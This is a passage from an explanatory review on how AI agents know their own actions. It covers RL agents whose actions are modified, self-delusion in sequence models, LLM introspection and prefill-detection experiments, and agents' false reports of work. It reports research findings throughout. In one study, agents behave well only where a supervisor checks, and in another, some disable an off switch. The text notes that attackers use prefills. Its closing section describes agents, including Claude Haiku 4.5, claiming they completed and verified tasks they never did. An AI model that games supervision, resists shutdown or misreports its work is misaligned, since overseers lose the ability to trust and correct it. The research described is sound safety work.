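Torresan and colleagues trained ten action-aware and ten action-unaware agents in a small T-shaped maze. None of the agents knew at the start what their moves would do. The action-aware agents reached the goal consistently from the 33rd episode, apart from a few lapses, and the action-unaware agents from the 36th, with slightly more mistakes overall. In a three-by-three grid with 256 possible sequences, all the action-aware agents first succeeded together in episode 37, and all the action-unaware agents in episode 38. Both kinds then got worse, and in some episodes fewer than half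 of them reached the goal. The action-unaware agents had larger drops in performance.

Action-unaware agents need more computation. At each step, an action-aware agent updates its estimate of the past once, but an action-unaware agent does so once for every action sequence it is considering. With ten moves on the grid instead of four, the action-unaware agent would have more than a million sequences to check.

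The success rates were similar in large part because the mazes were simple. The agents always saw exactly which tile they were on, and each move always had the same effect, so an agent could usually infer its move from its change of position. An agent with good feedback can evidently manage without an efference copy, but these mazes don't test how it would do with poor feedback. They also don't test what happens when the record of past actions is wrong, because the environment carried out every command correctly.

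### When something changes the action on the way

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen actions may be changed before they are executed. A supervisor may overrule the agent, a safety filter may block certain moves, or a damaged motor may produce a different movement. In their model, the agent finds out afterwards which action was executed, so it has no false belief about what happened. They asked whether the agent learns to expect the interference.

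The answer depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, one of the most common, keeps an estimate of how much reward each action in each state will eventually bring. After each step it moves the estimate for the executed action toward

reward received + γ × value of the best action in the next state

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula takes for granted that the agent will be able to carry out the best action next time. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning therefore settles on the policy that would be best if nobody ever interfered, provided it keeps trying every action in every state.

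Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the agent's actual next action instead of the best one. When something can change the agent's actions before they are executed, "actual next action" has two meanings. Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the agent's policy selects, and ends up ignoring interference just as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, so it takes future interference into account, but not interference with the action it is choosing now. Evolution strategies try out many policies and keep those that earn the most reward, so they adapt to any interference.

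Langlois and Everitt compared the four in a small game. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. In the simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 points and exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3 points respectively. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent loses 3 points. The last column follows from these rules.

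| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose reality and completed the task properly would average 1.8. Evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be the better choice despite its terrible score, because its failures make the scoring flaw obvious to the supervisor.

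Ignoring interference is not always safer. In one further test, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. The other two algorithms avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

A designer can get both right by deciding which action to record for the agent. If the record contains the move the drunken agent chose, Q-learning treats the stumbling as a property of the world and learns to avoid whisky. If it contains the move that was executed, Q-learning ignores the stumbling. Designers of safety filters, which replace unsafe actions with permitted ones, face a similar decision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes two ways to train with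 these filters. If the filter counts as part of the environment, the agent keeps proposing unsafe actions and learns what follows from them. If the filter counts as part of the agent, the agent learns a policy made up only of safe actions.

### Taking one's own action as evidence

A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from the items before it. Language models work this way, as do some programs that control robots or play games. One can turn such a model into an agent by training it on recordings of an expert and then letting it do whatever it predicts the expert would do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can go wrong even if the model predicts the expert perfectly.

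The trouble arises when the expert knew something that the recordings leave out. Suppose that a prize is usually on the left or usually on the right, and the model considers the two hypotheses equally likely. The expert knows which is true. They go left with probability 0.9 if the prize is usually on the left, and with probability 0.1 if it is usually on the right. If the model watches the expert go left, Bayes' rule gives

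P(prize usually left | expert goes left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

This is correct, because the expert's choice reflects what the expert knows. Now suppose the model itself has to move. It predicts that the expert would go left with probability 0.5, effectively flips a coin, and goes left. If it treats its own move like the expert's, it again concludes that the prize is usually on the left with probability 0.9. But it chose without knowing where the prize was, so it would have gone left with probability 0.5 under either hypothesis. With 0.5 in place of both 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.5, so the model has learned nothing about the prize by moving. Ortega and colleagues call the mistaken inference a self-delusion.

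Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. In causal notation, P(hypothesis | do(left)) is the probability of a hypothesis after someone has set the action to "left" from outside, which cuts the link between the action and its usual causes. The model must still learn from what it observes next. Suppose a model that goes left finds the prize 80% of the time if the prize is usually on the left, and 20% if it is usually on the right. The model goes left twice and finds nothing either time.

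| Event | Belief in "usually left", own action as evidence | Belief in "usually left", own action as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before acting | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Goes left | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Finds nothing | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Goes left again | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Finds nothing again | 0.84 | 0.06 |

The deluded model becomes more confident with each failed move to the left, because the move multiplies its odds by 9 and the failure divides them by only 4. The correct model reverses its belief after one failure and would probably go right next.

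A model that treats its action as an intervention must still remember that action. An empty spot is evidence about the prize only if the model remembers that it went left. The model has to use its action to interpret the result, but not as evidence of what the world was like beforehand. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the brain's use of the efference copy.

They also ran the two kinds of model on a gambling task with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The imitated expert played the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In three runs of 20 rounds, the model that took its own choices as evidence got stuck on a wrong machine twice. In one of these runs it played the same bad machine in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won only five times. As before, choosing a machine multiplied the odds that it was the best one, rather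 than any particular other machine, by 6, while a loss only divided them by 3. The model that treated its choices as interventions tried more machines early on and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three runs. Three runs of each model only illustrate the effect, but it follows from the mathematics.

Even a universal predictor can have this problem. Wyeth and Hutter analysed a version of AIXI that treats its actions and observations as one sequence, so a hypothesis gains weight by predicting what the agent does as well as what it sees. They showed that this agent may never become reliably certain of even a trivial rule, that each observation copies the action before it. The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling its predictions so that they add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic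 environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that Wyeth and Hutter meant this agent to illustrate the failures of the approach, not to be a good design.

### Can training remove the delusion?

A model can safely treat its own actions as evidence of what the expert knew if its observations already reveal that knowledge. Otherwise, it has to learn not to treat them as evidence. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act while an expert says at each step what they would have done. The model learns to predict the expert's choices, but the history it learns from contains its own actions and their real consequences. Recordings alone are not enough, because they don't show what would have happened if the expert had done what the model did.

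Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found a remedy that doesn't need an expert. They imagined a model that has learned from a stock trader with inside knowledge. Every purchase and sale in its data made a profit, so the model expects to profit whatever it does, although its own trades are guesses. If its developers retrained it on its own trades, it would learn that many of them lose money, and it would stop treating its purchases as evidence that the price is about to rise. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining eliminates the delusion, and confirmed the effect with small models in simple games.

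Douglas and colleagues suggest that language models make the same mistake. Without information about who wrote a paper, a model may guess "Maxwell". That name then becomes part of its input. In the training data, a confidently stated name usually came from someone who knew, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. Assistants are also trained on their own output, for example when people rate their answers, and Douglas and colleagues think this may be one reason such training helps. They did not test this on language models.

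They also describe a related error, in which a model mispredicts its own future actions. In a game of three rounds, a player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Suppose a model has learned from players who choose at random, and its developers ask it to act like a winner. Only a quarter of random players who start with a diamond go on to win, so most winners started with a heart, and the model picks a diamond first only a third of the time. It picks the best opening too rarely because it predicts random play in the later rounds, although after a diamond it would play them perfectly. Retraining the model on its own games raises the share of diamond openings from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and eventually toward 1, as its data come to reflect how it actually plays.

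### Learning which effects are one's own

An agent that knows its action and reads it correctly still has to find out which of the changes it observes result from that action. A comparator needs a forward model that predicts only the effects of the agent's own commands, but the agent observes these effects mixed with everything else that happens. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, mention a two-legged robot that learned its forward model by walking on flat ground. The model included the pull of gravity among the effects of the robot's steps, so it would make wrong predictions on Mars.

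Wilkins and Stathis let the agent compare each action with doing nothing:

effect of action *a* = expected next observation after *a* − expected next observation after doing nothing

A neural network learns to predict the change that follows each action, including doing nothing. Its prediction for doing nothing is the world's contribution, and any difference an action makes to that prediction is the agent's contribution. If a falling pole would speed up by 0.3 units without a push and speeds up by 0.5 with one, the push accounts for 0.2. In the comparator model, a prediction error counts as a sign of outside influence. This network also predicts outside influences, so an error only means that it needs more training.

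Three simulations tested the method. In the first, where a pole was balanced on a cart, it separated the effect of the agent's pushes from that of gravity. In the video game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, it attributed the chicken's movement to the agent and the traffic to the world. In a three-dimensional scene, the agent turned its view while the platform beneath it rotated the other way. The two rotations largely cancelled out, but the network still recovered both. An agent that looked only for visible changes would have concluded that its action had done nothing. This test was easier, however, because the platform's colour showed which way it was about to turn.

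The method has strict requirements. The designer must specify which action counts as doing nothing, and this isn't always obvious. For example, letting go of a door that one has been holding open takes no effort, but it makes the door close. The outside world must also behave the same way whether or not the agent acts, which is no longer true once other people or agents react to the agent. Finally, the method covers only effects on the next observation, but an email may take hours to have any effect.

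*Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (Kahl, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that keeps a running score of how well it is in control. The agent steers a simulated spaceship past obstacles while a sideways drift pushes it off course. A fast process updates the score by comparing each intended movement with the perceived one. A slower process monitors the score and switches to another strategy if control stays poor for too long. The agent can't tell from the score whether control is poor because the drift is strong or because its forward model is bad.

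### A robot in front of a mirror

In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) tested whether a humanoid robot could recognize its reflection by movement alone. They gave it two comparators. One predicts from the robot's joint angles where its hand should appear in the camera image, and measures the error. The other, a pretrained neural network, estimates whether the motion in the image fits the way the arm is moving. The robot adds up evidence from both until it can decide whether it is looking at itself. The second comparator addresses Zaadnoordijk and her co-authors' objection that a match alone is not enough.

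The robot waved its arm from side to side in front of a mirror, pausing at random. At first it couldn't predict where the hand in the mirror would be, so it spent about ten seconds learning to do so and then waved again. Lanillos and colleagues ran ten trials in each of ten positions, and the robot recognized itself in all 100. When it faced a robot of the same type that made the same movements with its own random pauses, it found no relation it could learn and always classified the other robot as someone else. It also distinguished itself from a person who tried to copy its movements.

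The random pauses make this possible because another agent can't easily guess when the next wave will start. If the other agent moved in perfect synchrony, the robot would mistake that agent for itself. Participants in the 1997 experiment made a mistake like this when they took an experimenter's similar hand movement for their own. But a perfect imitator's hand moves because the robot's hand moves, so the robot would be right that it had caused the movement and wrong only about whose hand it was. Lanillos and colleagues treat "Is that me?" as equivalent to "Did I generate those sensor values?", but the two questions have different answers when the imitator is good enough.

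The experiment was also much simpler than the mirror test, in which an animal has to use its reflection to find a mark on its own body. The robot tracked a single moving shape, used only one arm and ignored what the figure in the mirror looked like.

### Actions as beliefs that make themselves true

All these agents have a fixed list of possible actions, even when they don't know which one they took. *FixDT*, an essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski, describes a decision theory that doesn't use such a list. The name is short for "fixed-point decision theory", and Demski credits the ideas mainly to Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and others.

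A FixDT agent starts with a function *f* that describes how the world would respond to its beliefs. If the agent assigns probability *p* to an event, *f*(*p*) is the probability that the event will then happen. For tomorrow's weather, *f*(*p*) is the same whatever the agent believes, but for a motor wired to the agent's beliefs, it rises with *p*. The agent must settle on a fixed point, a probability for which *f*(*p*) = *p*, because any other probability would be wrong once the agent believed it. If there are several fixed points, the agent picks the one with the best expected results. When both "the motor will certainly run" and "the motor will certainly not run" are fixed points, the agent starts the motor by believing that it will run.

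In such an agent, intending to act and believing that one will act are the same thing. CR, the patient who believed that she had moved her paralysed arm, shows how beliefs about one's own actions can be wrong. A FixDT agent with a correct *f* couldn't share her belief, because *f* is zero for a paralysed arm whatever the agent expects. But the agent would first have to learn that the paralysis had changed *f*.

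Demski doubts that it could, because the agent only sees what happens at the probability it settled on. Suppose there is a good fixed point and a bad one, and a false hypothesis pulls every belief halfway toward the bad one. If this hypothesis has enough weight, the agent ends up at the bad fixed point. There the false hypothesis makes the same prediction as the true one, so no observation will count against it, and the agent never discovers the good fixed point.

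An agent learns a fixed point more easily if it is attractive, meaning that the world's response lies closer to the fixed point than the agent's belief does. If the agent expects the motor to run with probability 0.9 and it runs 96% of the time, hypotheses that pushed the belief upward gain credit, and the belief moves toward 1. Near a repulsive fixed point, the evidence moves the belief away from it. Demski suggests that an agent might learn only the attractive fixed points, which could be the ones it least wants. A designer could build motors that shift the agent's beliefs toward good outcomes before acting on those beliefs, but then part of the decision would happen in the motors.

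A commenter replied that choosing only among attractive fixed points may be good enough, and that the next question is whether such an agent would learn which part of the world it controls. Suppose that it watches two lamps. It controls one of them and the other comes on at random half the time, but it doesn't know which is which. The lamp it controls responds according to

*f*(*p*) = ½ + ½ × ∛(2*p* − 1)

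which makes 0 and 1 attractive. If the agent gives both hypotheses equal weight, it can consistently expect each lamp to come on with a probability of about 68%. The lamp it controls will then come on about 85% of the time and the other 50%, so the evidence soon favours the correct hypothesis. Once that has a weight of 90%, the agent can expect the first lamp with a probability of 93% and the second with 52%. It gains control of the lamp as it learns that it has it.

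However, an expectation of 50% for both lamps is also consistent. An agent that settled there would see both lamps behave like coin flips and would never discover that one of them was responding to its expectation. If that lamp's response pushed the agent's expectation away from certainty and toward 50%, the agent could settle only at 50%. The example also assumes that the agent starts with the two correct hypotheses and knows exactly how the lamp responds. Demski presents his doubts as reasons for pessimism, not as a proof that FixDT must fail, but proving that it can succeed would first require extending the theory from single decisions to sequences of them.

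## How language models tell their own words from inserted ones

Ortega and colleagues' remedy for self-delusion requires a language model to treat its own words differently from everyone else's, so the model has to know which words are its own. The text doesn't always show this. Labels in the model's input mark each message as the user's or the assistant's, but a developer can insert text, called a prefill, under the assistant's label as if the model had written it. Safety researchers use prefills to see how a model would continue after misbehaving, and attackers use them to get answers the model would normally refuse.

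Someone who finds an odd sentence in her own letter can ask whether she meant to write it. A model could make a similar check if its internal state still held a trace of what it had been about to write. It could also judge without such a trace, by rereading the conversation and estimating whether it would have written the passage. Researchers can try to tell these methods apart by changing the model's internal state while leaving the text unchanged.

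### A word forced into the reply

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called its activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injected concepts into the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. To find the numbers that represent "bread", for example, he recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He could then inject the concept by adding the result to the activations for another text.

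In one experiment, a researcher showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced it to reply with a random word. When he asked whether it had meant to say the word or had said it by accident, the model usually said it was an accident. He then repeated the test, but injected the word's concept into the model's activations for the sentence, before the reply. The visible conversation stayed the same, but the model was more likely to say it had meant the word.

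Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and added two controls. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.1.

| Injected concept | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | The model usually disowned the word |
| The forced word | On the sentence, before the reply | It disowned the word less often |
| A random other word | On the sentence, before the reply | It disowned the word more often than with the matching concept |
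| The forced word | On the question after the reply | No similar effect |

The effect therefore requires the matching concept to be active before the reply. An arbitrary disturbance of the activations isn't enough, and neither is activating the concept only when the model answers the question.

When the model accepted a word, it sometimes made up a reason. In one example, it tried to explain why "bread" had come to mind, then recognized that the explanation was bizarre and backed away from it. Lindsey did not count such answers as disowning the word, so his measure doesn't show how firmly the model claimed the word as its own.

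In Wegner and Wheatley's cursor experiment, people likewise claimed more authorship of a forced stop on the swan when they heard "swan" just before it than when they heard it just afterwards. In both cases, a thought planted by someone else increased the claim of authorship if it came first and fitted what happened. The answers are similar, but the mechanisms behind them may be quite different.

Lindsey's results show that the model's verdict depends on its internal state from before the reply as well as on the visible text. They don't show that this state is a plan. The injection may have changed how the model represented the sentence, making "bread" seem a natural response to it when the model looked back. Lindsey describes a spectrum between recomputing an answer from the raw text and consulting a stored intention.

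Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, though many other Claude models showed it to some degree. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest when Lindsey injected the concept slightly past the middle layer.

### Less uncertainty about its own text

Lindsey asked the model about its words directly. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for signs that a model distinguishes its own text even when nobody asks. They measured how uncertain the model was about each next token. A model gives every possible next token a probability *p*, and the entropy of these probabilities is

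H = −Σ p × ln p

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and the result is in nats. If two tokens are equally likely and nothing else is possible, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If one of them has a probability of 99%, it is only about 0.06.

G. and Lindsey report that the entropy of a model's next-token predictions is three to four times lower on text the model generated itself (on-policy text) than on other text. The gap was even larger in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, where median entropy was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages. An entropy of 1.74 nats is about the uncertainty of a choice between six equally likely tokens. But web pages differ from chat answers in ways other than authorship, so G. and Lindsey also had five models answer the same 20 questions and measured each model's entropy on all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest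 entropy on its own answers.

The base version of Llama, which had only learned to predict existing text, showed almost no difference between its successor's answers and those of other models. The effect appears with post-training, which later turns a base model into an assistant, and it grows with model size. In the same kind of comparison, it was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

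G. and Lindsey also followed OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, through its post-training. After training to imitate example answers, the model had lower entropy on its own text only when the text appeared under the assistant's label. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the effect to text under the user's label and text with no label. Neither stage trained the model on text it was generating at the time, so the effect does not require learning from the consequences of its own output.

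Surprise is part of the explanation. It is measured as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, added tokens ranging from the most expected to less likely ones, and measured the entropy of the model's following prediction. The more surprising the token was relative to the model's expectations, the more the entropy rose. Within a chat, entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. They then shifted the model's activations in the direction that represents high surprise, without changing the text, and the entropy rose. Shifting the activations that represent entropy had almost no effect.

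Surprise is a kind of prediction error, so this process resembles a comparator. But predictable text from elsewhere can also produce a small error. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) had models summarize news articles and compared the summaries with ones written by people. For one model, Ministral-3-8B, the human summaries tended to be less surprising than its own. Low surprise is therefore an unreliable sign of authorship. The low entropy may also be only a tendency to continue familiar text with confidence, without anything in the model that represents the text as its own. G. and Lindsey call the effect implicit recognition but leave open how a model determines that a text is on-policy.

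### A topic chosen before the first word

The forced-word experiment did not show whether a model has a plan to compare with its output. G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. For every request, the post-trained model's topics were much more consistent than the base model's.

Consistent choices could mean that the model commits to a topic before writing, or only that it reliably starts with the same words. To test whether it commits, G. and Lindsey started some answers with text that set the topic, such as "Haggis is", taken from the model's own answer to "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The post-trained model was more uncertain about the rest of its answer when this text followed a request to think of a food than when it followed the request to describe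 haggis. The base model showed the opposite effect, perhaps because the inserted text narrowed down what could follow.

They then tested whether the stored intention affects what the model says about its own answer. They told Llama there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its answer, and asked it to end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

As a model reads each token, it stores intermediate results in a cache and uses them when processing later tokens. Patching means replacing some of these stored results with results from another run. G. and Lindsey replaced only those for the user's request, so the visible request was still "Think of a food" while the cache held the results for "Describe haggis".

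| Start of the answer | Verdict without the patch | Verdict with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose a food itself | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| The researchers inserted "Haggis is" | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The patch could produce the false alarm in the first row in all eight topic areas, although the best moment to apply it varied. The test in the second row used the five areas in which short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the patch, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 in these areas. Afterward, it was below 0.01 in four of them and 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

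G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic with the user's request and compares it with the answer. But the patch replaces everything the model stored about the request, not just the intended topic. If the cache represents a request about haggis, an answer about pizza looks wrong even to a reader who never planned anything. A stricter test would change only the intended topic. Until someone runs it, the experiment shows that the verdict depends on comparing the answer with earlier internal states, but not that those states are an intention in the everyday sense.

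The model also explained its verdicts. In one sample, it said its answer was prefilled, giving as its reason that the first sentence seemed more poetic than its usual tone. That reason may have had little to do with what caused the verdict, since changing the cache can reverse such a verdict without changing a word of the answer.

### Two separate mechanisms

G. and Lindsey found that the model's verdict changed even when they applied the patch after the model had finished its answer, just before it began to analyse that answer. By then the patch could no longer affect how uncertain the model had been while writing, so the model doesn't reach its verdict by noticing that the inserted text was surprising. It apparently makes the comparison only when it has to give a verdict.

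They also split the effect of the patch into the part along the activation directions that represent entropy and surprise, and the remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect. At least in this model, the implicit response to its own text and the explicit report about it therefore depend on different mechanisms.

This resembles the result with the typists, whose fingers slowed only after real errors while their reports followed the screen. When the late patch made Llama disown an answer it had written, its low entropy while writing was like the typists' normal speed after an inserted error, and its verdict was like their mistaken report. But this is only an analogy, because Llama's verdict, unlike the typists' reports, depended partly on stored states that no reader of the text could see.

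Training may be able to connect the two mechanisms. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to answer questions about their own processing, such as how high the entropy was at a particular word. Researchers can check these answers against the computation. A model with this ability would still have to learn how low entropy relates to authorship, and Ministral's response to the human summaries suggests that the relationship is weak.

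### Noticing an earlier injection

A more direct test of whether models have access to their earlier states is to inject a concept and ask whether they notice it. According to the web version of Lindsey's paper, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named an injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. None of the production Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. But Lindsey left the injection on while the model answered, so the concept could influence the answer directly.

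Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, avoided this problem with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then switched the injection off before asking about it. They fixed the wording of that exchange in advance, so the model couldn't infer the concept from its own strange output, and any trace of the injection had to be in the cache.

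When the model was simply asked whether it detected an injected thought, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and summarized Lindsey's findings raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

The model's internal layers contained a much clearer signal of the injection than its answers did. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues translated each layer's activations into the answer the model would give if processing stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. One possible reason is that post-training teaches models to deny having such abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports this idea. Suppressing the activations associated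 with refusals raised successful introspection from 4.6% to 24.1% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

The 32-billion-parameter model also retained some information about which concept the researchers had injected. When it chose from a shuffled list of nine concepts, under the most favourable wording, its late layers identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". But *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) concluded that two larger open models could detect that something had been injected but not identify what it was.

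Detection also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, meaningless filler text helped the model more than the document about introspection did. With the filler, its accuracy averaged over trials with and without an injection was 84%, against 50% for guessing. In Llama-3.3-70B, which they tested under the original wording, the document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) likewise found that models' reports about injected concepts are narrow and sensitive to the prompt.

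Two critiques question whether models detect injections or only notice that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Two open models that had seemed to detect injections also reported them in these trials. They still failed to distinguish the two cases when given the option to say that the prompt was responsible. The study tested injected thoughts, but the same explanation could apply to forced words. A model might disown "bread" because it is an odd reply, without keeping track of who wrote it. Lindsey's injection would then have worked by making the word seem less odd.

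*Introspection or entropy*, an online analysis of 14 open models, found that injections also push answers to unrelated questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", toward uncertainty. This shift is easy to miss in the model's answers, because if the odds against "yes" fall from 22,000 to 1 to 150 to 1, the model is much less certain but will still answer "no". On average across the models, injections moved answers about injected thoughts no further toward "yes" than they moved answers about plain facts.

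A defender of the 32-billion-parameter study pointed out in a reply that the analysis left the injection on while the model answered. This matters most for naming the concept, since an active injection makes the model more likely to say the concept's name. The reply doesn't completely remove the worry about uncertainty. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injections barely changed the probability of "yes" for simple factual questions, but raised it by up to 26 percentage points for questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. They claim only that the model can report an intervention, not that it monitors its own thoughts.

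### Labels, style and success

Newer models can sometimes recognize prefills in longer and more realistic texts, though often from superficial clues. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbusters. They kept the questions on which a model always gave the same answer, and inserted text that argued for the opposite choice. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said no in 9–35% of cases, depending on where they had inserted it, and never denied writing text that was its own. Under the most favourable conditions, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

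In 32–40% of trials, Opus 4.5 either disowned the prefilled text but followed it anyway, or claimed the text as its own but returned to its usual preference. Rewriting inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models detect it more often, but did not consistently make them resist it more. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference. Like G. and Lindsey's results, this suggests that a model's report and its behaviour can depend on different information, although their results concerned higher entropy rather than a return to a preference.

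Wang and colleagues also used transcripts in which agents tried to fix software bugs with tools. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own transcripts from other models' fairly well, but did little better than chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of the apparent skill came from hidden formatting tags that the test software had left in GPT-5.2's messages. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were also more likely to claim a transcript if the agent had succeeded, so an agent's claim to have done something may partly reflect how well it turned out. When the researchers just asked models to continue a conversation containing inserted text, the models almost never mentioned it.

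If inserted text is not suspicious in itself, its label may determine whether a model identifies the text as its own. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical messages under the label for the assistant, the user or the developer's instructions. The probability that Qwen3.8-27B answered that it had written the message was 0.77 under its own label and at most 0.07 under the others, although it had not necessarily written any of the messages. Of 25 open models, 13 had a distinct internal mark for text under their own label, and seven of these also identified such text as their own when asked. No model without the mark did so. When the researchers replaced the mark with the one for a user's message in six models, those models stopped identifying the text as their own.

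When text has no labels showing who wrote it, how well models recognize their own words depends on the question they are asked. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a post-trained model can distinguish its own writing from that of people and other models, often after a sentence or two. But when two models in *Represented but misread* (2026) were asked whether messages came from a person or an AI, one called at most 7% of its own messages AI-written and the other at most 14%. The paper argues that models represent authorship internally but misread it when they answer.

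A model can therefore use the label, the style, the quality of the result and its earlier internal states to recognize its own words, but someone who inserts text can imitate the label and the style. Lindsey's experiment and the patching experiment suggest that the earlier states can matter even when the visible text stays the same. But the most detailed evidence comes from Llama-3.1-70B, which was already well behind the best models when G. and Lindsey tested it. They used short, simple requests without tools, whereas an agent's transcript alternates between its own text and long tool results, files and web pages. G. and Lindsey don't know how such a mixture would affect their results.

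### Authorship and effect

Even a model that always recognized its own words would know only what it had written, not whether its commands had worked. If an agent's call to save a report matches its plan, the agent has good evidence that it issued the command it intended. But the call would match the plan just as well if the disk was full and no file was saved.

Better access to its own plans would therefore not protect an agent from the mistake of CR, the patient who believed she had moved her paralysed arm. But it could help the agent avoid claiming a decision it did not make. If the agent recognized that someone had inserted the tool call, it could truthfully say that it had not decided to save the file, even if the file is there.

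## When AI agents report work they did not do

Besides being wrong about what their commands achieved, some agents report commands they never issued. Researchers count false reports by comparing the agent's final message with its transcript or with the state of the environment. The transcript shows, for example, whether the agent opened a file, and the state of the environment shows whether a refund went through.

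### Four kinds of false report

An agent may report an action that it never attempted, or one that failed. It may act and report the effect without checking it. Or it may do part of the work and report that it did all of it. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses a list of 31 error types, some of which roughly match these four cases.

| Where the link breaks | What the agent reports | Closest error type in *Agent-Diff* |
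|---|---|---|
| Never attempted | An action that does not appear in its transcript | Action hallucination |
| Attempted but failed | Success, although the evidence shows failure | Outcome hallucination |
| Effect never checked | A state of the world it has not observed | State hallucination, if the state does not exist |
| Scope overstated | A finished task, although part of it remains | Premature termination |

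An unchecked claim may still be true, as it usually would be with the "turn off lights" command that Lin and colleagues describe.

Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models on 224 office tasks in copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file-storage service Box and the project-management tool Linear. Their software compared the databases before and after each run, and an AI judge labelled the errors in about 4,000 transcripts. The judge found some form of hallucination in 36.8% of runs, ranging from 12.3% for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 61.7% for Llama 4 Scout. This category also covers errors such as inventing an ability that a tool does not have, so 36.8% is not the rate of false reports. In 29.5% of runs, agents stopped too early or left out steps they had planned.

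In one run, the model gpt-oss-120b planned several changes to a set of calendars, including deleting an old one. It made the other changes but never tried to delete the old calendar, then reported that all the tasks were complete.

In another run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a "hub" in Box and add some files to it. It had no documentation for this feature, which was newer than most of the tested models' training data. It found the eight files and tried to add them to a "collection", which is a different feature, but the responses were empty. When it listed the existing collections, it found only "Favorites" and wrote that this was not the right one. It then told the user that it had created the hub, added the eight files and verified the result. With the documentation, the same model created the hub, added the files and listed the hub's contents to confirm that they were there. Its report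 made much the same claims and was accurate.

### A flight booking that the agent never saw confirmed

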